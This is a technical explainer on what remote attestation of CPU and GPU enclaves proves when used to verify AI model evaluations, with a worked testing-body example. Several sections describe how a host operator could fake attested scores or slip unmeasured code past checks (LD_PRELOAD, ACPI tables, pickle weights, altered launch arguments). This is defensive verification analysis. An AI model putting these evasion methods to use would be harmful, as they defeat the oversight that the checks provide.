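# What remote attestation of CPU and GPU enclaves does and does not prove

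## What is remote attestation, and why do AI verification proposals use it?

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of what it loaded at startup. The evidence is a short message containing fingerprints of the machine's firmware, code and configuration, signed with a key held in one of its chips. Cloud customers use remote attestation to check that a provider runs their software unaltered. Researchers who study how states and regulators could check compliance with AI rules have proposed using it to confirm what an AI developer did inside its own data centre, which is harder.

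The difficulty in both cases is that whoever owns a computer controls it. The owner installs the operating system and can read the memory, swap one program for another, and send back any output. A remote customer sees only the output. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list some ways for an AI provider to exploit this, such as serving a smaller or more coarsely rounded model than the one it advertises, or skipping part of the data in a training job that a customer has paid for. Rival companies or states have a greater temptation to cheat each other, and the owner may have years of physical access to the chips.

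Suppose that a testing body has written a program, T, which puts questions to an AI model and computes a score. It wants to test a model, M, that belongs to a rival, but the rival will not share M's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The testing body will not share its questions either, because a developer that has seen them can train for them. So it asks the rival to run T on M in the rival's own data centre, inside a confidential virtual machine with one GPU, and it receives a score and a signed report. Without the report, the testing body would have to take the rival's word for the score.

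### Enclaves, hashes and keys

An enclave is an area of a chip and its memory that hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operator. Vendors usually call it a trusted execution environment, or TEE. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, even the operating system's kernel cannot read an enclave's memory, the hardware disables debugging features that would let an operator watch or alter the program, and the enclave can produce a signed document about the code it runs. In the common design, the processor encrypts the enclave's data before sending it to main memory, using a key that no software can read. The operator manages that memory but can read only ciphertext there.

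Early enclaves, such as Intel SGX's, protected a single application, had little memory and needed purpose-built software. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and runs ordinary programs with little change. Because AI work also needs a GPU, which is a separate chip, NVIDIA has given its data-centre GPUs a confidential mode, starting with the H100. The GPU has its own key and issues its own signed report, and the link between it and the CPU carries only encrypted data.

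The fingerprints are hashes, which are short strings of fixed length that a hash function computes from files of any size. Changing a single bit of a file changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code, firmware or configuration that the hardware or firmware takes as it loads the item. Measurements can form a chain. Code in read-only memory hashes the next program before starting it, that program hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and so on. No program in the chain can rewrite the entry about itself, because the program before it made that entry.

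A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed it and that nobody has altered the message since. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) points out that a signature alone shows only that some key signed the message's hash. The checker therefore also needs a certificate, which is a signed statement, in this case that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given make. The manufacturer signs the certificate, often through an intermediate key that has its own certificate. The checker follows this chain of certificates up to a root key that it already accepts as the manufacturer's.

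The checking stops at the root of trust, which is the part of the hardware, together with its key, that the checker assumes is correct because no lower layer checks it. In the example, the testing body makes this assumption about both the Intel or AMD processor and the NVIDIA GPU.

### Who checks whom

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical specifications for the internet, defines a common vocabulary for remote attestation in RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The document is informational and does not specify a message format. It separates the roles that parties play from the messages that pass between them. The terms apply to T and M as follows.

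| Term in RFC 9334 | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device that produces evidence about itself | The rival's server, with its processor, confidential virtual machine and GPU |
| Evidence | A set of claims about the device's state | The processor's report and the GPU's report |
| Endorsement | A secure statement, usually from the manufacturer, that the device can measure and sign correctly | The manufacturers' certificates for the two chips |
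| Reference value | The value against which the verifier compares a claim | The expected hashes of the firmware and of the agreed software |
| Verifier | The party that appraises the evidence | The testing body |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The testing body, or a regulator to which it passes the score |

One body may hold several roles. RFC 9334 describes two arrangements for cases where the verifier and relying party are separate. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier for assessment. In both models, the relying party depends on the verifier as well as on the chip makers. This would matter, for example, to a treaty secretariat that has no laboratory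 of its own and needs an outside verifier.

Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the machine that evidence can bear on, from trust, which is the relying party's choice. The relying party has to write its own policy on what counts as good enough.

### One exchange, step by step

Before anything runs, the testing body and the rival agree on a software image that contains an operating system, the software that runs the model, and the code of T. Each can hash the image to get a reference value. The questions in T and the weights of M are secret, so they stay out of the image.

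1. The testing body generates a nonce, a random number that it will use once, and sends it to the confidential virtual machine.
2. Software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in encrypted memory. It requests a report from the processor and supplies the nonce and a hash of the public key, which go into the report beside the measurements.
3. The virtual machine obtains another report from the GPU and sends both to the testing body, together with the public key and the certificates.
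4. The testing body checks the signatures along the certificate chains, compares the measurements with the reference values, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. If any check fails, it stops.
5. The testing body encrypts its questions with the public key and sends them, along with a second nonce. The rival, after making the same checks, encrypts the weights of M for the same key. Only software that holds the private key, inside the enclave, can decrypt either.
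6. T hashes the weights, puts its questions to M and computes the score. The virtual machine then requests a final report that includes the second nonce and a hash over the score and the model hash.
7. The testing body receives the score, the model hash and the final report, repeats its checks, recomputes the hash, and accepts the score if everything agrees.

The three comparisons in the fourth step are the core of the procedure. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the same three comparisons for scoring grant applications. The order of the steps also matters, because if the weights or the questions entered the virtual machine before anyone had checked the report, those secrets would be in an environment that nobody had verified.

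A prototype of something close to this exchange already exists. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) loaded an auditor's code and test data and a provider's model into an enclave, ran the test there, and had the enclave sign a statement binding the hashes of the model, code and data to the result. Their design publishes that statement in a public log. A user who later sends the model a prompt receives a report that links the prompt, the answer, the model's hash and the earlier test score. They ran three standard benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which they had to compress to fit the enclave's memory.

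### The attraction for AI verification

Much of remote attestation's appeal is that it protects secrets. A rule on AI is hard to check without seeing models, data and code, which companies and governments least want to show. Remote attestation lets an inspector learn that agreed code ran in an enclave while the weights stay encrypted to everyone outside it, including the inspector. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include security features built into AI chips as one of six layers by which states could check each other. They think this layer gives the most transparency into what a chip is used for, but they expect that it could be circumvented until research solves several hard problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust.

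*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also calls the methods for running tests in enclaves "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but doubts that existing hardware is secure enough for use between states. The proposed uses have expanded nonetheless. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says enclaves might let a regulator confirm that a given safety evaluation produced a given result, that a developer kept a prohibited dataset out of training, and that total training compute stayed under a threshold. The last two involve much more than one run of T on M.

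Verification proposals also use remote attestation because the main cryptographic alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, takes much longer to produce. A provider attaches such a proof to an output so that anyone can check that a particular model produced it, without seeing the model or trusting a chip maker. Xia and colleagues put the time to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a 2,048-token prompt (tokens are the word fragments that models process) at close to 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Proving one step of fine-tuning, by their figures, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says that the most efficient full proof system he knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model itself takes to process the prompt. The gap may be closing. A vendor has claimed 53 tokens a second, with proofs, for a 31-billion-parameter model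 on a single H100, though only in a blog post without peer review.

Enclaves slow programs down far less because a program runs much the same inside one as outside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models with protection on and off, using one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and virtual machines running under Intel TDX. Protection reduced the speed at which models answered by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40 per cent with untuned standard software. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13 per cent. Arithmetic on the GPU barely slowed; the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only performance, taking the enclave's security as given. On an older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference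 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found delays of roughly 21 to 30 per cent, depending on the model.

Even the worst of these figures is much smaller than a factor of 70. The prototype of Schnabl and colleagues cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but it ran only on CPUs. They expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. The B200 measurements also make an objection from 2025 out of date. Proposals that year noted that confidential mode on the H100 worked with only one GPU at a time, so a large model would not fit.

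Song raises the objection that attestation moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attackers who infer secrets from timing and other side effects. A testing body that would not take the rival's word must instead trust Intel and NVIDIA. If the rival is a state with influence over one of those firms, the testing body may have gained little.

The hardware is already commercially available. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, Google Cloud's Confidential VMs and Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines were all available in 2025. Gloria Z, writing on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil as companies running private AI services of this design by June 2026. The companies want to prove to users that they cannot read users' data, and she argues that a treaty inspector could build on the same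 checks without requiring firms to install something new.

However, *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, which many businesses use to access large models, offers inference inside an enclave through its interface. Gloria Z herself thinks companies have little commercial reason to make their enclaves withstand a hostile state, because their customers worry instead about a dishonest operator cutting corners.

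The testing body now has a score and an attestation report that has passed every check. It wants to claim that test T ran and is sound, that nobody altered the software between the start and the score, that the machine was genuine and computed correctly, and that model M is the one the rival actually offers to the public. Which of these claims does the report support?

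## What do CPU and GPU reports contain, and what follows from a valid one?

The testing body holds one report from the rival's CPU and one from its GPU. Each consists of hashes, version numbers and settings, all signed by the chip. Neither contains the software, the questions or the model, so the testing body can draw conclusions only by comparing these short values with values it already has.

### How a measurement is built

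A machine loads many pieces of software as it starts, while a chip has room for only a few hashes. Intel and AMD therefore fold each new item into a running hash. In Intel's TDX, every confidential virtual machine has four running hashes, in 48-byte registers that all start at zero. Software can change a register only through an operation called extend. The cloud vendor enclaive's *Attestation Report* gives the formula:

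new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function with a 48-byte output, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

As a simplified example, suppose each update multiplies the register's old value by 3 and adds the new measurement. If the kernel measures 5 and the boot parameters measure 8, the register goes from 0 to 5 and then to 23. Loading them in the opposite order takes it to 8 and then to 29, and a modified kernel that measures 6 takes it to 6 and then to 26. The final value depends on every item and on their order. Under this toy rule, however, an operator who has loaded the modified kernel can restore the expected value by next loading something that measures 5, since 3 × 6 + 5 = 23. With SHA-384, nobody knows how to find such a compensating item.

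A verifier cannot tell from the final value which items went into it, so it needs either an expected value, computed in advance from the right items, or a log of the items. It checks a log by running the items through the same formula and comparing the result with the final value. The log does not need a signature, because a log with an item missing would produce a different value, but the verifier still has to recognise every item in it.

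The security company CENSUS tried this on Google's cloud with Intel TDX for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). It built an Ubuntu image with the kernel, initial file system and boot parameters in a single file, and compared the reported registers with values from the machine's event log. Register 1, which covers the kernel, matched exactly. Register 2 stayed at zero because this kind of image skips the boot loader that would otherwise extend it. Register 0, which covers configuration data from the firmware, varies more from one boot to the next, and CENSUS did not compute it in advance. A testing body that wanted to check every register would have to do so.

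AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a single running hash, the launch digest, and finalizes it before the virtual machine starts. The hypervisor, the host's software for creating virtual machines, supplies the first memory pages one by one. For each page, AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes the old digest together with the page and its metadata, according to Edgeless Systems' documentation for its container software. The host therefore cannot choose what the digest records. If the host also supplies the digest that the virtual machine's owner expects, the secure processor will not start the machine unless its own result matches.

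SEV-SNP has no registers for software that loads later, so operators try to cover as much as they can with the launch digest. Secret Network's *amd sev snp attestation report key fields* lists the firmware, the kernel, its command line, both file systems and the file that names the containers to start as covered. How much the digest can cover depends on the virtual machine's firmware. AMD's guide to attestation on its server processors limits checks of the kernel, the initial file system and the command line to virtual machines that start with OVMF/EDK II, an open-source firmware.

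### What an Intel or AMD processor signs

The two processor reports have much the same structure.

| What the field records | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Software at launch | MRTD: the initial contents, usually the virtual machine's firmware | MEASUREMENT: the launch digest |
| Software that loads afterwards | RTMR0 to RTMR3: the four registers | No field |
| The vendor's protective firmware | MRSEAM: a hash of the TDX module, with version numbers | Version numbers |
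| Policy and debugging | Attributes, including a debug flag | Guest policy, including a debug flag and the oldest firmware interface that the guest accepts |
| Values from the host at launch | Identifiers for configuration and owner, often zero | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes |
| Value from software inside | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Signing key | An attestation key that Intel's platform key certifies | A key specific to the chip, or one that AMD issues to a cloud provider |

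A verifier has little means of independently judging the TDX module, Intel's code for keeping confidential virtual machines apart from the host. CENSUS rebuilt a different Intel component, the one that signs reports, from its public source code and got the same hash as the version Intel ships. In April 2025 it found no such procedure for the TDX module, so it had to take MRSEAM as a black box. It could reproduce the measurement of Google's virtual machine firmware from a signed binary, but Google does not publish the source. The testing body is better placed on firmware, because it and the rival can agree on open-source firmware for their own image.

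If the debug flag is on, the host can read the memory that the enclave is supposed to hide, and the measurements still match. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) lists a command for decrypting a guest's memory among the firmware's debugging functions. The rival cannot hide the flag, because the signature covers it, but the testing body has to check it and reject the report if debugging is on. The testing body also has to decide which firmware versions it will accept. In a sample result that Intel (2026) gives for its own verification service, debugging is off, but the platform status is "OutOfDate" and six security advisories are listed.

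TDX creates a signed report in two steps. The TDX module first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A quoting enclave, written by Intel and running outside the confidential virtual machine, then signs the report with an attestation key that it derives from a secret in the chip. A platform certification key certifies the attestation key, and the certification key's own certificate chains through an intermediate certificate to Intel's root.

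Intel burns two secrets into each processor and keeps a copy of one of them. CENSUS points out that Intel can therefore derive the private half of the platform certification key and could use it to re-sign an altered report that would pass every certificate check. It calls this malicious and unlikely, though pressure from a state could make it more likely.

On AMD's chips, the secure processor signs the report itself. According to the parser in Debian's *abi.go*, the report is 1,184 bytes long and has an elliptic-curve signature over a SHA-384 hash. The signing key usually belongs to one chip and one firmware version. AMD also lets cloud providers load a key that it issues to them. A report signed with that key proves that the provider runs a genuine AMD platform without identifying the chip.

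### Binding an output to a report

The chip copies 64 bytes supplied by software into the report without interpreting them. Because the signature covers the whole report, it ties those bytes to the measurements beside them. Software normally uses this field to include a result, such as a test score, in the evidence, usually as a hash because most results are too long to fit. On TDX, software can also extend one of the registers with a hash of the result. Phala's vendor documentation, *attestation fields*, lists public keys, nonces and hashes of an application's state as common uses of the 64-byte field.

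The exchange over T and M uses the field twice, first for the nonce and the hash of the virtual machine's public key. A host that substituted a key of its own would produce a different hash, so the testing body can safely encrypt its questions with the key that matches. At the end the field holds the second nonce and a hash h, where

h = SHA-256(score ‖ model hash)

A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte SHA-256 hash fill the 64 bytes exactly. If the rival changed a score from 71 to 78 on the way out, the testing body would compute a different h. To get a signature over the new hash, the rival would have to request a report from inside a virtual machine with the same measurements.

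The binding can fail at that last condition, because the chip signs whatever 64 bytes the virtual machine supplies. If the agreed image also contained a remote login for maintenance, someone at the rival could log in, write a small program that requested a report over a score of 78, and get one that passed every check. The measurement would still be right, because the login was part of the agreed image. The binding therefore holds only if T's code is the only software in the image that can fill the field, which the testing body has to establish by reading the image. On AMD's chips, the report gives some help by recording the privilege level, from 0 to 3, that the request came from. An image could reserve the most privileged level for the code that handles scores.

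SEV-SNP also has a HOST_DATA field, which the host fills at launch and the software inside reads, rather than the other way around. Edgeless Systems uses it to store the hash of a policy for the virtual machine's containers. The rival would set this value, and the testing body could compare it with the hash of a policy that both had agreed on.

### What an NVIDIA GPU signs

NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs produce reports. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the Hopper-generation H100 from patents, presentations and experiments with the kernel driver, the only part whose source is open. The paper labels some of its account as speculation. It does not settle which of the GPU's internal processors generates the report, because NVIDIA's patents name one and an NVIDIA presentation suggests another.

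In their account, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, code in read-only memory loads and authenticates the next piece of firmware and measures certain hardware fuses. The GPU derives an attestation key from these measurements, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. The full chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. Because a hostile operator may have altered the driver, the verifier discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy.

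The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting, and a block that identifies the versions of the driver and the video BIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier uses these versions to fetch two reference manifests from NVIDIA, one for the driver and one for the video BIOS. It checks the signatures on both and compares the 64 records with the values that the manifests allow. Verification fails if any record does not match.

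The testing body learns less from this comparison than from the one for the processor, where it can hash the agreed image itself and knows what the image contains. For the GPU, NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and publishes the reference values. Users who opened the manifests found entries with names such as Measurement_1 and Measurement_2, but nothing linking the values to particular pieces of firmware or settings. A match shows that the GPU is in a state that NVIDIA approves, but the testing body cannot learn from the manifests what that state is.

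The name of the driver manifest is misleading too. Its entries cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. According to the same reply, "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." A user in the thread had compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver and was surprised that the check still passed.

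NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can extract from a check. The current version has 31 claims for each GPU, and most describe the check itself: whether the certificates are valid, whether the nonce matched, and whether the verifier could fetch and parse the manifests. The others include the hardware model, an identifier for the individual GPU, the firmware versions, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

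The GPU report has no separate claim for confidential mode, but reflects it through the measured settings. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), a GPU in developer mode, which leaves the protections incomplete, fails attestation. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until the GPU's "ready" switch is on. CENSUS found that the report does not reflect this switch.

No claim in the GPU's report identifies a process, a container or a model, a limit that also answers a question on NVIDIA's forum, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*. This is because the GPU measures its firmware as it starts, and programs arrive later as encrypted packets from the driver. The GPU checks that each packet came from a holder of the session keys and then runs it, but keeps no signed record of what it ran, for how long, or how much it computed. From the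 GPU's report alone, the testing body could not distinguish a run of T on M from a run of anything else.

Intel's sample result for two of the newer Blackwell GPUs shows that their reports contain the same claims, but configurations that pass attestation can still differ in how well they protect data. NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 describe a mode, for Hopper only, in which eight GPUs serve one virtual machine and data passes between the GPUs unencrypted. This doesn't affect T, which runs on one GPU. For a model that needs eight, the testing body would have to find out which mode the machine was in and whether the rival could tap the links between the GPUs.

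### How the two reports are joined

Neither report identifies the other chip, so two valid reports alone do not show that the processor and the GPU worked together. The NVIDIA kernel driver inside the confidential virtual machine links the two. When the driver starts, it uses SPDM, a standard protocol for device authentication, to establish a shared secret with a processor on the GPU. Both sides use this secret to derive the keys for all further traffic, 44 of them on an H100. Every command and block of data then crosses the host's memory in a form that the host cannot alter undetected and, in most cases, cannot read.

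The testing body's confidence in the GPU therefore depends on the driver, which the GPU's report does not cover. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the handshake or the encryption. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's report, through its measurement of the software image. Intel describes attestation of the GPU alone as incomplete and recommends combining it with attestation of the virtual machine.

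Whether the processor's report covers the driver depends on how the image is built. CENSUS's test machine installed the driver with a script at first boot, after the kernel had loaded, which was too late for the driver to be measured in the register that covers the kernel. One remedy CENSUS names is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each disk block against a tree of hashes as the kernel reads it. If the top hash of that tree is among the boot parameters, the launch measurements cover the contents of the whole disk. The image that the testing body and the rival agree on would need the driver on such a disk.

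The two results have to reach the remote party together. When CENSUS ran its tests, Intel's combined service did not work on Google's cloud, so CENSUS linked the results by hand. Its client sent a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine. The server generated a key pair and a certificate, then obtained a processor report with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the 64-byte field. After checking the report, the client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server presented the certificate whose hash was in the report. The server attested the GPU and returned the result over this connection, and the client then uploaded its workload.

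The certificate hash links the GPU result to the processor's report, but this link is only as trustworthy as the server program. For example, the server chose the GPU's nonce, and the client had to rely on it for that. Secret Network's format links the two reports more closely because the 64-byte field holds both the certificate's fingerprint and the GPU report's nonce, so the processor's signature covers the nonce that the GPU's report must contain.

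Intel now offers a service, Intel Trust Authority, that combines CPU and GPU attestation. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, the service accepts evidence from the virtual machine and from up to eight GPUs in one request. It checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA's verification service, and returns a signed token with both results. Intel lists the H100 and B200 as supported.

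This saves a verifier a good deal of work, but the verifier then relies on two online services as well as two chipmakers. CENSUS advises clients to compare the token's contents with the original report, because otherwise their trust rests on the service instead of the hardware. One reason for the advice is a bug that CENSUS found during testing and reported to Intel. Intel's service can also run NVIDIA's checking software locally, but it still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA.

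Chip makers are moving part of the link out of the driver. Gu and colleagues describe designs from Intel and AMD, called Trusted I/O, in which a trusted component on the processor's side authenticates the GPU and passes the evidence to the virtual machine. The GPU could then access the virtual machine's private memory directly instead of going through shared memory. The virtual machine's software would still decide whether to accept the GPU, so the testing body would still have to check that software.

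### What a successful check proves

The reasoning behind a single successful check has four premises.

1. The key that signed the report belongs to a genuine chip of the stated make, and nobody has used it outside that chip.
2. The chip and its firmware measure correctly, report what they measured, and keep the host out of the enclave.
3. The reference value is the hash of the software that the verifier means to accept.
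4. The chip produced the report after the verifier sent its nonce.

If all four hold, and the measurements, debug flag and version numbers meet the verifier's policy, it follows that **after the verifier sent its nonce, an enclave on a genuine chip, which had started from the accepted software, requested this report and supplied the 64 bytes in it.**

The checks settle only part of this. The verifier chose the nonce at random, so finding it in the report is good evidence that the report is new. The certificates show that the manufacturer issued the key to a chip, but not that the key is still secret, and a report signed with a stolen key would look the same as a genuine one. The exchange cannot show that the firmware measures correctly, because the firmware produces the evidence. Whether the reference value is right depends on what the verifier did before the exchange began: who built the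 image, who read its source code, and whether the hash came from that build.

The verifier must therefore get most of its confidence from elsewhere. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of the first three premises and certain of the fourth, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 15 per cent, so the conclusion may have as little as 85 per cent support. A determined rival can make this worse by attacking whichever premise is weakest.

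For T and M, a valid processor report lets us conclude that an enclave started from the agreed image and supplied the second nonce and the hash h. A conclusion about the score requires two more premises.

5. The agreed image contains the driver, and it sends work only to a GPU whose own report has passed. The four premises above must hold for that GPU too, with NVIDIA's manifests as the reference values.
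6. Only T's code in the image can fill the 64-byte field, and it fills it with the score that it computed and the hash of the weights that it loaded.

With these, the testing body may conclude that the agreed code for T ran on a genuine processor and GPU and reported a score of 71 for weights with this particular hash. This is much stronger evidence than the rival's word. It supports part of what the testing body wanted to claim, namely that T ran and that the machine was genuine.

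The remaining claims need evidence that neither report contains. The testing body can judge whether T is a sound test only by examining T. The measurements were taken when the virtual machine started, apart from any later entries in Intel's registers, so they do not rule out a change between then and the score. Neither report records whether the GPU did its arithmetic correctly. The evidence includes a hash that T's code computed over the weights it received, but the rival chose which weights to send, so the hash does not prove that they are M's.

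## Does a launch measurement show what is running later?

Suppose the confidential virtual machine starts at 09:00 and the testing body, T, checks its report a minute later. T then asks M several thousand questions and produces the score at 17:00. The measurement describes the software that the processor loaded at 09:00, but the score depends on everything that ran in the next eight hours.

Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. It arises whenever a program checks something and relies on it later, and someone else can change it in between. It could arise even inside T, which reads M's weights from a disk that the rival's host provides. If T reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, the host can supply M the first time and a different model the second time, and the final report will still contain M's hash. T can prevent this by copying the file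 into encrypted memory first, then hashing and loading that copy.

Requesting another report at 17:00 does not by itself show what is running then. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, the secure processor finalizes the launch digest at startup, and all subsequent reports contain that same value. The 17:00 report would therefore have a new nonce and signature, but its measurement would still date from 09:00.

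Most customers do not repeat attestation after startup. In a post on its Blackwell GPUs that was online by July 2026, NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as "typically a one-time startup event" and presents this as an advantage, because attestation then adds no delay to individual requests.

### What can change after launch

According to the primer, a typical launch measurement leaves out file systems mounted from disk later, downloaded code, and changes to the machine's state as it runs. Much of the software on a confidential virtual machine can fall into these categories by design. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, for example, the virtual machine starts with a minimal operating system and then pulls the application's container images into encrypted memory.

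*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, gives a reason to work this way. The processor has to receive its first code unencrypted, so an owner who wants to keep code secret can start with a small program that fetches the rest from encrypted storage. The launch measurement then covers only the small program, and the verifier depends on that program to check whatever it fetches. Encrypting the disk may not be enough. Trail of Bits, a security company, has disclosed flaws in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a Linux disk encryption format. The flaws let someone with access to the disks, such as the rival who owns them in our example, extract data and modify the contents.

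Interpreted code has a similar problem. Much AI software is written in Python, and a Python program is a text file that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. If a measurement covers the interpreter but not the scripts, the testing body cannot determine from it what the interpreter will do.

AI frameworks also compile many GPU kernels, the programs that run on the GPU, during the job, once they know the size of the data. NVIDIA's post describes a library called FlashInfer that times several candidate kernels and selects the fastest for each shape of data. Two runs from the same image may therefore use different kernels. This is tolerable if the image contains the compiler and the source of every candidate, because the testing body can review them all in advance. It would be a serious problem if the framework could download new kernels during the run, because the GPU's report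 doesn't record what the GPU ran.

The hardest change to detect is one made by exploiting a bug. An attacker who takes over the running operating system can alter code in memory without restarting the machine, so the hardware takes no new measurement. Gloria Z notes that a compromised kernel could modify programs, swap shared libraries or alter configuration files. The measurement would still match, because the right software did start at 09:00. The rival has many ways to attack because it controls the virtual machine's network packets, disk blocks and virtual devices, as well as the weights file.

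### Inputs that never entered the hash

The rival may not need to change anything after launch, because the measured software can run unaltered and still behave differently if an input was not measured. A measurement is complete if it covers every input that shapes the software's behaviour, including environment variables, launch arguments and feature flags. Gloria Z thinks incomplete coverage is perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

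Suppose T's software takes the maximum length of an answer as a launch argument. The two sides agreed on 4,096 tokens, but the rival sets it to 16. M's answers stop before they reach a conclusion, so its score on a test of dangerous capabilities falls. If the argument is on the measured kernel command line, the launch measurement changes and the testing body rejects the report, but if the host passes it in on a separate disk, the measurement stays the same.

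Trail of Bits found problems of this kind in WhatsApp's Private Processing, which runs AI features such as message summaries inside enclaves so that Meta cannot read the messages. The service uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The auditors examined it in February 2025, before launch, with full access to the source code and the deployed machines. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta insider with physical access. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. Two of the eight involved inputs from the host that no measurement covered.

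In the first, the host gave each virtual machine a disk image with configuration files and certificates. One file set environment variables for a program that ran at startup. Linux has an environment variable, LD_PRELOAD, that loads a chosen library into a program before the program's own code runs. The virtual machine also copied in every ".json" file from a certain folder. An engineer with access to the host could therefore have put a malicious library on the disk as "evil.json", pointed LD_PRELOAD at it, and had it run with full administrative rights. Clients would have checked the attestation, found nothing wrong, and sent their messages.

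The other high-severity case involved ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs that the operating system runs at startup. The host supplies these tables, and they are not part of the virtual machine's initial memory, so the launch digest did not cover them. The auditors wrote a table for a fake device, started a virtual machine with it, and confirmed that the program in the table had written a value they chose to a memory address they chose.

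Meta fixed the two problems differently. The host can still supply the environment file, but the measured software now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 harmless characters. For the hardware tables, Meta added the expected hash to the launch digest, and a new boot loader checks the host's tables against that hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers to measure everything an enclave loads or treat it as potentially hostile, and each of Meta's fixes takes one of these options.

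A hash of files' contents may not show how the system uses those files. Meta hashed the contents of its private files, such as prompts and model weights, in order of file name, but did not hash the names. Hess and colleagues showed that an insider could rename files without changing the folder's hash, for example to make the system use a prompt meant for short conversations in long ones. Meta left this low-severity issue open, replying that these files cannot introduce unmeasured code.

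That reply depends on another fix. At the time of the audit, Meta's servers loaded model weights from pickle files, a Python format that can run arbitrary code when opened. The auditors rated the issue informational, and Meta has since moved to software that does not load pickle files.

The same weakness would be much worse for T and M, because the rival supplies the weights. If T opened M as a pickle file, the rival could include a program that requested a signed report over any score the rival chose. T should accept weights only in a format that holds numbers and no code.

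Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all rated low or informational. The consultants found no sign that Meta could obtain user data during processing, but they did not review NVIDIA's firmware and drivers or test physical attacks. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation rather than to the idea of enclaves, but expects other deployments to repeat them. A rival with reason to look for such flaws would be harder to guard against than a company that invited auditors.

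### Extending the check past launch

**Runtime registers and event logs** let software add to the measurement after launch. On Intel TDX, the virtual machine can extend one of its four registers with each new item before using it. Under the earlier toy rule (triple the old value, add the new measurement), weights that measure 4 and questions that measure 7 take the register from 0 to 4 and then to 19. If someone loads a maintenance tool that measures 2 at 14:00, the register ends at 59, and replaying the event log gives that value only if the log lists the tool.

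The weakness is that software has to make the entry. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can do so automatically when Linux starts a program, but a compromised kernel can load a program without recording it. Code that an attacker injects directly into memory creates no entry either.

SEV-SNP has no such registers, so designs for AMD chips usually add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many PCs, to provide them. ANSSI warns that cloud providers often supply both this component and the boot firmware, and that the attestation report may not cover every layer. The testing body would have to require a virtual TPM that the launch digest covers.

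*PS-UIE* (2026) argues that existing mechanisms protect the kernel's integrity but leave ordinary programs exposed. It proposes that a layer with higher privileges than the kernel measure those programs and enforce the result, so that an attacker who controls the kernel could not switch the checks off. The verifier must trust this extra layer, and the checks could still miss a bug that misdirects a correct program without replacing it.

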